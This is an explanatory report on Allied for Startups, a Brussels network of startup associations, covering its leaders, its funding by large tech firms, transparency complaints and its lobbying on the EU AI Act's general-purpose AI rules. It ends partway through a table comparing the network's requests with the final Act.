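# Allied for Startups: its leadership and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

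## What is Allied for Startups, and who leads it?

Allied for Startups (AFS) is a network of national and regional startup associations that lobbies European Union institutions from an office in Brussels. Its members represent young technology companies, and AFS argues for them on EU legislation in areas such as data, taxation, online platforms and artificial intelligence. One of those laws is the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that governs how companies may build, sell and use AI systems. AFS first commented on the Act in April 2021, one day after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it. AFS has had three successive leaders since then.

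AFS is legally an *asbl*, the Belgian form of a non-profit association. It joined the EU Transparency Register on 1 September 2015. Lobby organisations declare their aims, staff, spending and funding in this public database.

### An association of associations

In that register, AFS described its members as "regional and national trade associations, charities and not for profit organisations", according to LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, a copy of the entry from about 2021. A founder who wants a say in AFS therefore joins a national body that belongs to it.

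For example, Germany's startup association, the Startup-Verband, lists AFS among seven organisations it belongs to in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V* (2026). The Startup-Verband had 1,034 members in July 2024, of which 19 were individuals and the rest companies or other organisations. A Berlin AI company in the Startup-Verband is therefore connected to AFS only through the German association. The company can influence that association's view, and the association is one of some forty in the AFS network.

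The Startup-Verband also belongs to a second network, the European Startup Network, and lobbies the German government on the AI Act in its own name. It sent papers to the economics ministry in March 2024 and to the digital ministry in October 2025 as part of a campaign for lean, uniform supervision across Europe. Those papers are a more reliable guide to the views of German startups than AFS statements, which have to suit associations from many countries.

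Allied for Startups (AFS) says in *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* that it has grown from 14 members to more than 40. The growth has not been steady, since AFS claimed over 45 member organisations in April 2021 and over 40 in June 2023. These figures count associations and don't show how many startups those associations represent. Some of the members are outside Europe. In 2020 TechRound, a startup news site, reported that the network reached 33 countries on four continents.

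In June 2026, Allied for Startups' *Our team* page listed seven people from member associations on its Continental Council. They represented Startup Hungary, France Digitale, Roma Startup, the Estonian Founders Society, the Dutch Startup Association, Danish Entrepreneurs and Britain's Startup Coalition. The Startup-Verband had no seat. AFS did not explain on the page what the council decides.

### The founders

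AFS traces its origin to 2013, when Melissa Blaustein was working in Paris. She met Marie Ekeland, Simon Schaefer, Michael McGeary and Gianmarco Carnovale after all five had attended a startup policy event in London. They wanted founders to have a voice in government, so they set up a network to help startup associations work together across borders. TechRound gives 2014 as the founding year. Both dates could be right if the group met in 2013 and set up the organisation in 2014, but AFS's account is not detailed enough to confirm this.

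Three of the five still hold posts. Schaefer is President, McGeary is Treasurer, and Carnovale, who chairs Roma Startup, sits on the Continental Council.

### The AI Act in brief

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are those intended for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or credit scoring. Companies that make or use them must meet testing, documentation, transparency and notification requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. For a third class, which includes chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else counts as minimal risk. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* places the vast majority of systems in this last class and gives spam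 filters and recommender systems as examples.

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. If a startup sells software for ranking job applicants, the startup is the provider and an employer that uses the software is the deployer.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) did not fit this scheme because it has no single intended use. The same model may draft marketing emails in one product and rank job applicants in another, so nobody can assign it to a risk class by its purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal set no separate duties for such models. In the 2023 negotiations, lawmakers argued over "foundation models", large models on which other products are built, and the final Act placed separate duties on providers of what it calls "general-purpose AI models". Allied for Startups opposed that step, arguing in its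 *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups* that rules for a technology without a specific purpose contradict a law based on risk.

An EU regulation like the AI Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Each adopts a position on the Commission's proposal, and negotiators from all three institutions then settle the text in closed talks called a trilogue. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* dates the Council's position to December 2022 and the Parliament's to June 2023. Breton (2023), writing as a member of the Commission, says in *The European AI Act is here!* that the final trilogue round took 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023.

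The EU has already amended the Act. The AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays some duties for high-risk systems, as EU Transition Pathways reported. It entered into force in August 2026, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), a guide from ACT, another technology lobby group.

The table sets each stage beside the people who headed AFS and those who handled EU policy for it.

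| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Head of AFS | EU policy at AFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Melissa Blaustein, CEO | Benedikt Blomeyer, EU Policy Director |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Blaustein | Blomeyer or Inés Moreno-Alonso |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Probably Blaustein | Moreno-Alonso, EU Director |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Blaustein or Michael McGeary | Moreno-Alonso |
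| August 2024 | Entry into force | Serena Borbotti-Frison, Director-General | Unclear; Maxime Ricard was Policy Manager in May |
| August 2025 | GPAI duties begin to apply | Borbotti-Frison, with Simon Schaefer as President | Unclear |
| August 2026 | AI omnibus enters into force | Borbotti-Frison and Schaefer (as of June) | Vasco Pereira da Silva, Head of Policy; Romane Ganille on AI (as of June) |

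### Leadership during the negotiations

Blaustein was chief executive for most of the EU's negotiations on the Act. She had previously worked at the White House, at UN Women and with the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, according to Aspen Ideas' *Melissa Blaustein*. While running AFS, she also held office in Sausalito, California, where voters elected her to the city council in 2020. She was mayor in 2023, the year of the Parliament's vote and the final trilogue.

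In June 2021, two months after the Commission's proposal, Blaustein and 15 others signed an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden, then the US president (Allied for Startups, 2021). The signatories saw "regulatory confusion" in areas such as AI, privacy and platform legislation, and asked the EU and the United States to coordinate their rules closely. The letter is weak evidence of Blaustein's own view of the Act, because it was signed jointly, is about transatlantic trade, and mentions AI in only part of one sentence. The other signatories included Peter Kofler of Danish Entrepreneurs and Lucien Burm of the Dutch Startup Association, who now sit on the Continental Council.

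AFS gives no exact date for Blaustein's exit but says she stepped down after ten years, which means 2023 if counted from 2013. An Aspen Ideas profile that describes her year as mayor in the past tense still calls her founder and CEO, so the change may have come as late as the first half of 2024. McGeary had succeeded her by July 2024, when AFS called him its "outgoing CEO". AFS announced neither her departure nor his appointment in its releases between late June 2023 and July 2024.

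McGeary had been on the board since the founding. An undated profile from the Global Entrepreneurship Network (GEN) lists him as AFS's chief operating officer and secretary-treasurer but does not mention his time as chief executive. Of these roles, only treasurer appears on the 2026 team page. Earlier, he was head of public policy at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and chief political strategist at Engine, an American non-profit that connects startups with government. He also worked on two US presidential campaigns.

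AFS's press statements on the Act quoted its EU policy staff rather than Blaustein or McGeary. The first staff member quoted was Benedikt Blomeyer, whose work ranged from AI to online platform regulation, according to *Benedikt Blomeyer*, a profile by the Brussels think tank CERRE. He had worked for a small-business alliance and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and held a master's degree in international relations and economics from Johns Hopkins University.

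In November 2019, before there was a bill, Blomeyer responded to a list of questions about AI as AFS's Manager European Affairs. An expert group advising the Commission had drawn up the list so that companies could check whether their AI was trustworthy. Blomeyer (2019) pointed out that in many startups the founder may also run compliance, operations and human resources, and may lack deep expertise in any of them. He wanted the list to guide these founders without overloading them.

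By June 2020 he was EU Policy Director, and in that role he responded to the Commission's proposal in Allied for Startups' *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups will allow for innovation* (2021). He accepted the plan to single out high-risk uses. His main question was whether the law would be "proportionate to the potential risks that AI poses" while letting European startups benefit from the technology.

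At some point in the next two years, Inés Moreno-Alonso became EU Director and the lead voice on EU policy. When the Parliament adopted its position, Moreno-Alonso said in Allied for Startups' *AI Act Plenary vote* (2023) that the Act's success would depend on whether it helped startups compete, and called for clearer and simpler rules. AFS took a harder tone in December, two days after the trilogue ended, complaining in *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023) that the deal "differed enormously" from the Commission's original approach. It again quoted Moreno-Alonso, who began by applauding the lawmakers' intentions.

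In September 2023, AFS announced that Moreno-Alonso had also joined the advisory board of the Europe Startup Nations Alliance (ESNA), a body that links the Commission and national governments on startup policy (Allied for Startups, 2023). Borbotti-Frison joined the same board for the 2025–2026 term, according to Allied for Startups' *Serena Borbotti-Frison Appointed to ESNA Advisory Board for 2025-2026 Term* (2025).

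### Leadership since 2024

AFS changed leaders again on 1 July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force, when Serena Borbotti-Frison became Director-General (Allied for Startups, 2024). She came from French civic life rather than from technology or EU lobbying. For nearly five years she had been deputy chief executive and then chief executive of Tous Politiques!, an association that supports citizens, activists and progressive elected officials in France. She studied philosophy at the École normale supérieure and entrepreneurship at the business school ESSEC, and she is a founding member of Réseau Ariane, a feminist network for women in politics.

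Her best-documented remarks on AI concern its use more than its regulation. In September 2025 AFS and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, held a one-day policy workshop in Brussels, where 63 participants drafted proposals to speed up the adoption of AI. Borbotti-Frison and Sandro Gianella, an OpenAI policy head, signed the foreword to the two organisations' resulting report, *Hacktivate AI*. In it they called on Europe to "act boldly to foster AI uptake" and did not mention the AI Act. At a round table in April 2026 she described startups as both inventors and fast adopters of new technology, according to Allied for Startups' *Allies For Startups at the Roundtable on AI and Productivity* (2026).

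Schaefer became President in March 2025. He began as a designer with his own agency in 1997 and later invested in more than 50 young companies. He helped launch Factory Berlin, a startup campus that later expanded to Lisbon, and was the founding president of Startup Portugal. In late 2024 he helped start EU Inc, a campaign on behalf of European founders. In his statement on taking office, he discussed innovation and the next generation of founders but did not mention AI rules (Allied for Startups, 2025).

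### Staff and board

Allied for Startups had seven staff in June 2026, including Borbotti-Frison, and three had worked in or alongside the EU institutions. Pereira da Silva, the Head of Policy, had advised the Portuguese prime minister António Costa on European affairs and was a counsellor at Portugal's mission to the EU from 2021 to 2024. Diego Hansen Recalde, a policy officer, had worked in the office of Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner responsible for startups. Julia Plezia, the project coordinator, had worked with the Commission's task force on startups. Ganille, who handles day-to-day work on AI, completed a master's degree in European governance in 2024 and had previously worked in trade associations.

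The make-up of the board is less certain. AFS lists three "administrators", the usual word for the directors of a Belgian association: Schaefer as President, Borbotti-Frison as Secretary-General and McGeary as Treasurer. They may be the whole board, but SuperNova's *Lucien Burm*, a speaker's profile from a technology festival, describes Burm as a board member too. AFS lists him only on the Continental Council. No full, current list of directors appears to be public.

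AFS has also had an advisory board. The members it appointed in 2020 included Robert Madelin, a former head of the Commission's digital department, and Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament. The 2026 team page does not list an advisory board.

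## Who funds Allied for Startups, and whom does it speak for?

In February 2023, Camille Schyns reported in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that AFS's sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Schyns did not say how much each company had paid. Corporate Europe Observatory is a Brussels campaign group that works to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy.

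AFS replied that its sponsors have no voting rights and that "all our positions are formed in consultation with our startup association members".

The list may have changed since then. Allied for Startups (AFS) names no sponsors on its home page or in *Encouraging Collaboration, Fueling Innovation*, its page for prospective members. OpenAI has not been confirmed as a sponsor. It was not among the five companies Schyns listed, and its 2025 workshop with AFS is not evidence of funding.

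### What AFS has to declare

The EU Transparency Register reveals less about a lobby group's income than its name suggests. The current rules come from a 2021 agreement between the EU institutions, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. What an organisation must declare about its finances depends on whose interests it represents:

- Companies and associations that promote their own or their members' commercial interests estimate their yearly lobbying costs and pick a bracket, such as €100,000 to €199,999.
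- Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients name each client and the revenue it brings in.
- Organisations that represent no commercial interests declare their whole budget. They must also name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget.

AFS's members are mostly non-profit associations, but the startups those associations represent are businesses. In a nearly identical example, the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* classify a non-profit association that represents profit-making companies as representing commercial interests. If AFS is classified the same way, it must estimate what it spends on lobbying but does not have to list the companies that fund it. A charity with the same budget and sponsors would have to name every large sponsor and state how much each gave.

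Elsewhere, the guidelines state that registrants should disclose relationships "likely to imply a coordination" of their lobbying, and include sponsorship as an example. In practice, this leaves AFS to judge whether a sponsor's money is likely to lead to coordination.

A company that sponsors organisations in connection with its lobbying should itself list them, but disclosure depends on the company's diligence. Euronews (2024) reported that after a complaint about Amazon's entry, the company had to declare its links with two think tanks that it had left out.

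The cost estimate covers only what AFS spends on lobbying the EU. This includes the staff who lobby, their share of the rent, and spending on campaigns, events, travel, consultants and membership fees. Even an accurate estimate would therefore not show AFS's total income or how much of it comes from sponsors.

### The declared figures and the 2025 correction

For 2020, AFS declared lobbying costs of between €100,000 and €199,999, according to LobbyFacts. It had four lobbyists, equivalent to three full-time posts, and four passes to the European Parliament. By about 2021, it had held nine recorded meetings with the Commission. That count is a minimum, because the register covers only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and the heads of departments, not with more junior officials.

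These sums are small by industry standards. Digital companies and their associations declared €97 million of EU lobbying in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), so AFS accounted for at most about 0.2% of such spending. Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Google, four of the five sponsors on the 2023 list, each declared at least €6 million in 2024. A contribution that is small for one of these companies could pay for much of AFS's lobbying.

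AFS's declared figures may also be too low. On 10 October 2025 LobbyControl (2025), a German group that campaigns for lobbying transparency, shared a social media post accusing AFS of under-reporting its lobbying budget "for years". According to the post, the register forced AFS to correct its entry after LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained. The post did not give the old or new amount or the years affected, and it included no response from AFS. If the error went back to 2020, the bracket above is wrong.

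The two groups behind the complaint also run LobbyFacts. LobbyFacts copies the 2020 figures from what AFS itself declared, so this connection is no reason to doubt them.

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously despite how little detail there is. In September 2022 the same two groups gave the EU institutions a list of 431 register entries that they believed had inflated spending or the wrong category. The register's staff checked them all and found that only 3% were already correct, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022*. Staff accepted corrections in 59% of cases and removed the other 38% from the register. The groups were usually right about faulty entries, but the result also shows that such faults were common, and a wrong figure alone is not evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

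A correction also does not necessarily mean that the register's secretariat found misconduct. Anyone can complain to the secretariat, with evidence, within a year of an alleged breach of the register's code of conduct. The secretariat sends the complaint to the organisation, which has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the organisation corrects it within that time, the secretariat closes the case and the organisation stays on the register. Otherwise the secretariat draws up a report and can order a correction if it finds a breach. The post does not make clear which of these happened to AFS.

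The correction matters mostly because lobbying cost is the main financial figure the public gets from an association like AFS. It bears on how reliably AFS reports about itself, but it is not evidence that sponsors decide what AFS says.

### The MEPs' complaint

Three social democratic members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, had made that more serious accusation in October 2022, when they asked the register to investigate eight organisations. The complaints concerned lobbying on two laws that the EU had just adopted, rather than on the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, on which Schaldemose had led the Parliament's work, regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest of them.

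*Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022) lists nine complaints, two against Google and one each against Amazon, Meta, two large industry associations and three groups that claimed to represent small companies: AFS, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council. The MEPs alleged that the technology companies had given such groups money and instructions. According to the complaints quoted in Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, the groups had "pretended to be the official representatives" of small businesses while defending the companies' interests. The MEPs wanted the register to bar all eight organisations from the EU institutions if it upheld the complaints.

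They also wrote to Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, asking for an inquiry and the suspension of groups that broke the rules, according to Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*.

The clearest example of hidden lobbying in the press reports is a campaign called Targeting Startups, which was not on the register even though the two industry associations approached lawmakers on its behalf. Neither Lomas nor Techzine describes AFS doing anything comparable. Their accounts are stronger evidence that hidden lobbying took place around these laws than that AFS took part in it.

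Inés Moreno-Alonso, who then led AFS's EU work, answered that AFS fully complied with the rules and that its priorities come from a mandate that all its members vote on every year. She did not mention sponsors in her statement. Google and Amazon also denied breaking the rules, and Google said that it declared its sponsorships in a comprehensive list on the register's website.

No decision on the complaint against AFS appears to have been published. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in February 2023 that there had been no public follow-up. Of the 65 complaints the register received in 2022, ten were rejected as outside its scope, 44 were closed after the organisations cooperated, and 11 were still under investigation at the end of the year. No sanctions were imposed that year. The register's annual report does not name the organisations, so the AFS complaint could be in any of these groups.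 AFS was on the register in October 2025, so it had not been permanently removed.

Closing the case would not have cleared AFS of the charge, because in February 2024 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies, found maladministration in how the register handled complaints. The ombudsman called for "more thorough and meaningful investigations" in *Ombudsman calls on EU Transparency Register Secretariat to improve how it investigates* (2024). In their report on 2022, the register's staff had noted growing public concern about whose interests an organisation promotes, including through sponsorship.

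### Is AFS a front group?

The post that LobbyControl shared in 2025 called AFS a "Big Tech front group". A front group claims to speak for one set of people while it works for another. Any of three findings could show that AFS is one: its sponsors control its decisions, it depends on their money, or it follows their positions even when those positions would hurt startups.

Allied for Startups' formal rules give control to startup associations. According to the *Membership* page on its website in September 2024, full members must be non-profit startup organisations independent of government. Only full members can vote on the mandate and policy priorities, run for the board or elect it. For-profit organisations can join as affiliates if two-thirds of the board agree, but a company like Google could not outvote the associations under these rules, however much it paid.

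Members approve AFS's mandate once a year, and in between somebody has to decide which joint letters to sign and which amendments to support. Even without a vote, a sponsor could influence those decisions simply because AFS wants the sponsor's money again next year. This is a reason for caution rather than proof, since neither the MEPs' complaint, as reported, nor Schyns's account cites an instruction from a sponsor to AFS.

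There is much less evidence about AFS's funding than about that of the lobby group ACT. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) reported that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding. It also reported that ACT's positions on the Digital Markets Act were close to Apple's and that ACT had intervened in court cases on Apple's side, against the interests of the app developers it claimed to represent. Critics have named sponsors of AFS but have not shown what share of its budget they provide. Five sponsors might cover nearly all of AFS's costs or only a modest part. Having several sponsors could make AFS less dependent on any one company, but that would be little protection where all five want the same thing.

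The critics' best evidence is the positions AFS has taken. In September 2022, AFS signed a letter opposing rules for general-purpose AI. BSA, a software lobby created by Microsoft, had promoted the letter, while the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign because it saw no benefit for small companies. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that unnamed "observers" had found AFS's positions closely aligned with those of large technology companies. AFS answered that the proposed rules would also apply to many European startups.

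Such agreement could mean that sponsors shaped AFS's view, or that startups and large companies both wanted lighter rules. Disputes in which a sponsor gains at startups' expense, such as those over an app store's terms for admitting small developers, would help show which explanation is right. If AFS had campaigned against Apple or Google in such a dispute, the charge of sponsor influence would be much weaker. AFS's published replies to its critics in 2022, 2023 and 2026 cite no such case, but they were short answers to other accusations, so the omission does not prove that AFS never opposed a sponsor.

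This evidence therefore supports describing AFS as a network of startup associations that has taken money from large technology companies and often agreed with them, but not as a "front group." AFS has not published enough about its finances to show how far it depends on those companies. Policymakers have reason to ask about that funding when AFS presents a position as the view of startups.

### The Digital Fairness Act exchange

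AFS gave its fullest recent answer to such criticism in February 2026, in a dispute about consumer law. The European Commission was preparing a Digital Fairness Act, partly to restrict social media features that critics consider addictive. Corporate Europe Observatory published a report alleging that technology companies and their associations had lobbied to weaken or stop the act. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists AFS among the associations invited to respond, alongside companies including Apple, Google and Meta.

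Allied for Startups (2026) rejected the claim that it had tried to prevent new digital rights, pointing to its submission to the Commission, in which it supported consumer protection and transparency. It argued that new rules should not duplicate existing EU law on privacy, consumer rights and online platforms, and that they should reflect startups' more limited ability to handle complex regulation compared with large companies. It also said the rules should not favour one lawful business model over another, because many startups use advertising to offer free or cheap services.

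In the second part, AFS defended targeted advertising, which uses data about people to decide which adverts they see. It argued that broad restrictions would hurt young companies most, since targeting helps them find customers efficiently. It added that consumers benefit when new companies can compete with established ones. It accepted that lawmakers should address harmful practices, but wanted them to distinguish manipulation from lawful advertising and personalisation.

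This argument gives startups a plausible interest of their own, since a new company with little money may well need cheap ways to reach a small group of likely customers. But Google and Meta, both on the 2023 sponsor list, sell such advertising, so the position would also protect their business. The reply does not make clear whose interests AFS was representing. AFS discussed the merits of the law at length but said nothing about its own funding. The exchange also did not concern AI.

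## What did it ask for while the AI Act was negotiated?

While the EU negotiated the AI Act, AFS wanted startups to get help in meeting the rules for high-risk systems. From 2022 it also wanted lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI (GPAI) out of the Act. It got much of the help, but the final Act covers GPAI, though with lighter duties than those in some of the drafts AFS opposed.

### First requests, 2021 and 2022

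The Commission's proposal did not address general-purpose AI (GPAI), so AFS first focused on other issues. In its press release *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups* (2021), AFS welcomed the plan for regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which a company can test an AI system with a regulator's guidance. It also warned that heavy rules could put European startups at a disadvantage to competitors elsewhere. AFS does not appear to have published a formal reply to the Commission's consultation.

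By early 2022, Allied for Startups (AFS) had set out more specific requests in *What do startups need from the Artificial Intelligence Act?* Certification could take six months to a year, long enough to put a small company out of business, so AFS wanted startups to enter a sandbox or get a system certified in under four weeks. It said the Commission's demand for data sets "free of errors and complete" was almost impossible to meet. It also wanted officials to judge risk by how people use a system, so that a startup would not count as high-risk just for working in healthcare or education.

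In spring 2022, France, which was chairing the Council, proposed requirements for general-purpose AI systems. Allied for Startups objected that June in *Open Source* (2022). It argued that startups save money by building on freely available AI software, and that the new rules would discourage the people who write it. It asked lawmakers to return to the Commission's original text.

### The BSA letter

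Three months later AFS signed a joint statement with the same demand. BSA (2022), which led the effort, published it on 27 September on behalf of ten associations. They argued that covering GPAI would abandon the principle of regulating by risk. They said it would also burden harmless systems with retroactive duties that were almost impossible to meet, hurt open-source development and slow the spread of AI.

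The statement was aimed at a draft that had passed from the French Council presidency to the Czech one in July. *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (Open Future, 2022) reproduces a passage in which the associations object to the French text, while *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"* (Bordelon, 2022) refers to a Czech proposal.

AFS already opposed GPAI rules before it signed the BSA letter. The associations got only part of what they wanted. In December 2022 the Council kept GPAI in its text but left the Commission to decide later, after an impact assessment, how the high-risk requirements should apply to GPAI. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the delay as a win for large technology companies.

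AFS softened its wording the next month in *How would regulating general purpose AI impact startups?* (2023), which set conditions for "any regulatory approach", including a balanced division of responsibility between the companies that make models and those that build on them. The paper still warned that the duties would keep small companies from making models and leave other startups with fewer models to choose from.

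### The letter to the Parliament

AFS's open letter to the Parliament and its later statement on GPAI date from 2023, although its website lists both under 2024, after the negotiations had ended. The letter's PDF, Allied for Startups' *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023), is dated 12 June 2023, two days before the Parliament voted on its position. The statement's PDF has 23 October 2023 in its file name, and its text discusses what the "final version" of the Act should cover, which makes sense only before the December deal. The 2024 dates may reflect a move to a new website, but AFS does not explain them.

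Most of the letter concerned practical help. AFS asked for free sandboxes with similar rules in every country, because startups often move or change their business. If a startup's high-risk system met all the requirements when it left a sandbox, AFS wanted the startup to get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would treat the system as lawful unless someone showed otherwise. It also wanted startups on any advisory committee and in talks on technical standards, and it warned against "overregulating" foundation models.

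In October, AFS returned to a firmer position in *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*. It opposed rules on GPAI and foundation models, arguing that they would contradict the Act's design, keep startups out of the market and duplicate copyright law.

### Do model rules contradict the Act's design?

AFS argued that because GPAI has no single purpose, rules for it would clash with a law based on intended use and leave startups unable to tell whether an AI system counts as risky.

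This is a good objection to the Council's 2022 drafts, which would have applied high-risk requirements to a general-purpose system because somebody might put it to a high-risk use, even if nearly all its customers used it for translation. The objection is weaker against separate duties for model makers. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of what it does, so a startup selling one can classify it just as easily whether or not the company that trained the underlying model has duties of its own.

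Some risks also arise before anyone decides how to use a model. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, and more than 50 other signatories argued that general-purpose AI models carry inherent risks and should not be exempt. For instance, if a model has learned from its training data to rate women's CVs lower, the flaw can spread to every hiring product built on it. The company that trained the model is best placed to find the flaw.

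### Would the duties keep startups out?

AFS based this argument on one figure from a December 2022 survey, in which 45% of startups considered their AI system to be GPAI. AFS said that this made these startups subject to the proposed duties.

The number comes from Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which the German organisation appliedAI initiated and published with AI associations from several countries. AFS was not one of the partners. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Of these, 112 answered the question about GPAI, so 45% is about 50 companies. The *AI Act Impact Survey* cites an estimate of 1,600 AI startups in Europe in 2019 and states that it did not control for how well respondents knew the Act. About a third had not familiarised themselves with it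 beforehand.

The larger problem is that the questionnaire defined GPAI as a system that performs "generally applicable functions such as image or speech recognition", so a company selling only speech recognition could reasonably answer yes. The final Act places its GPAI duties on providers of models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which speech recognition software does not. A startup that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model could also have answered yes, although OpenAI is the model's provider.

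AFS could not have known the final definition in October 2023, but the Parliament had already proposed a narrower category of foundation models, and AFS used the 45% figure to argue against rules for those too. The Council's text exempted small and medium-sized companies from its GPAI duties unless they had ties to larger ones. Many of the 50 startups would probably not have been subject to the duties under either version.

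The survey expressed less opposition to GPAI rules than AFS did. Till Klein of appliedAI called regulating GPAI "a reasonable idea", since most large models come from outside the EU, but criticised lawmakers' proposed approach. The survey recommended that lawmakers consider startups' role as GPAI providers, but did not recommend dropping the rules.

Allied for Startups' *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey* also repeats the claim in the survey's executive summary that 16% of startups would consider stopping AI development or leaving the EU. That figure is doubtful, because the detailed results show around 12%, and give 16% as the share that expected the Act to help their business.

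AFS still had a point about the few startups that train large models themselves. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argued that about ten companies worldwide build the models covered by the Act's safety and security requirements, and that all of them can afford to comply. That is a good answer for the strictest duties, but the Act's basic duties for GPAI models also apply to smaller makers, for whom the paperwork takes up a larger share of staff time.

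### Does the data summary duplicate copyright law?

AFS objected to requiring makers of generative AI to provide a "detailed summary" of all their training data. It called the requirement unworkable and said that the EU's Copyright Directive already covered the area.

The Parliament had asked for less than that. Its text required a public summary of the use of copyrighted training data, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

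The directive and the summary also do different things. Article 4 of the directive lets a company copy works it can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The company does not have to reveal which works it copied, so a photographer who has opted out has no easy way to check whether a model maker respected that choice. A public summary gives the photographer a starting point for checking.

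Other industry groups made a more careful version of AFS's case. In DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a group of associations including BSA argued that the opt-out could already help with copyright problems in AI, and that lawmakers had added the new requirements late and without an impact assessment. The complaint about procedure is fair, but it does not show that the summary repeats an existing duty.

Whether the summary is workable depends on how much detail it needs. No company could usefully list every web page in a large training set. The final Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and its introductory text suggests naming the main data collections and describing the other sources. A startup that trained its model on a few well-known data sets could do that.

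### Who should carry the duties?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, thought AFS's policy would hurt the businesses it was meant to protect. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argued that only a handful of companies can afford to develop the most advanced models, while potentially hundreds of smaller ones build products on them. If the law exempted the model makers, it said, the smaller companies would be responsible for technology they had not built.

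A ten-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants might pay a much larger company for access to a language model, then add its own instructions, scoring and interface. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the small company would be the provider of a high-risk system.

If the model maker has no duties, as AFS wanted, the small company can test the rankings on sample CVs, keep records and let recruiters overrule the tool. But it cannot examine the model's training data (Article 10 of the Act), fully document how the model works (Article 11) or build in accuracy and robustness (Article 15). It also cannot guarantee that the model maker managed risk and quality properly, as Articles 9 and 17 require of high-risk providers. It has to obtain this information by contract, and a customer with ten employees has little bargaining power. If the model maker refuses, the company must find another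 supplier or drop the product.

If the model maker had to meet EU requirements before selling access, as the alliance wanted, it would check its data and document the model once, and all its customers could use the results. The small company would still have to test and document its own tool, but it wouldn't have to investigate the model.

The savings could matter a great deal. The startup survey quoted an EU estimate that a company of 50 people with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to bring one high-risk product to market. A company of ten people would struggle to pay even the lower amount.

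AFS's best reply is its warning that new duties might lead a model maker to raise its prices or stay out of Europe, leaving the ten-person company with fewer models to choose from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, though he later took this back. The risk is real, but a large model maker can spread its costs over many customers. The alliance's approach looks better for startups that buy their models, while AFS's suits those that make their own.

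To protect both, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance later asked for outside checks on very large, dominant models and lighter treatment for those made by startups. Its *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published days before the final deal, suggested distinguishing the two groups of models by computing power and by numbers of end users and business users.

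### How close was AFS to Google and Microsoft?

In 2022 AFS's position on GPAI differed little from those of Google and Microsoft, two of its sponsors. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and wanted compliance to fall on the companies that adapt them. Microsoft saw no need for a section on GPAI. It argued that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose, which is similar to AFS's argument about the Act's design.

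By autumn 2023 AFS wanted less regulation of foundation models than Microsoft did. On 17 October the press reported that negotiators were discussing tiers of rules, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. Microsoft had already told governments, in a paper dated 13 October, that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". Google wanted to limit the rules to the most capable models in high-risk uses, and rejected the proposed top tier. In a statement dated 23 October, AFS opposed regulating foundation models in general and did not discuss tiers.

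That omission is hard to explain by startups' interests alone. Microsoft's version would have spared nearly every startup, and AFS could have supported it as a compromise, as the DIGITAL SME Alliance did with a similar idea. AFS may simply have kept to the position its members had approved. All three objected to the copyright disclosure duty, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

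AFS also asked for free sandboxes and seats for startups on advisory bodies. These requests are more clearly linked to its members, since they would do little for Google or Microsoft.

### What did the final Act give AFS?

The table compares AFS's main requests with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| AFS's request | The final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to sandboxes | Free for startups and other small companies, except for exceptional costs (Article 58) | Mostly granted |
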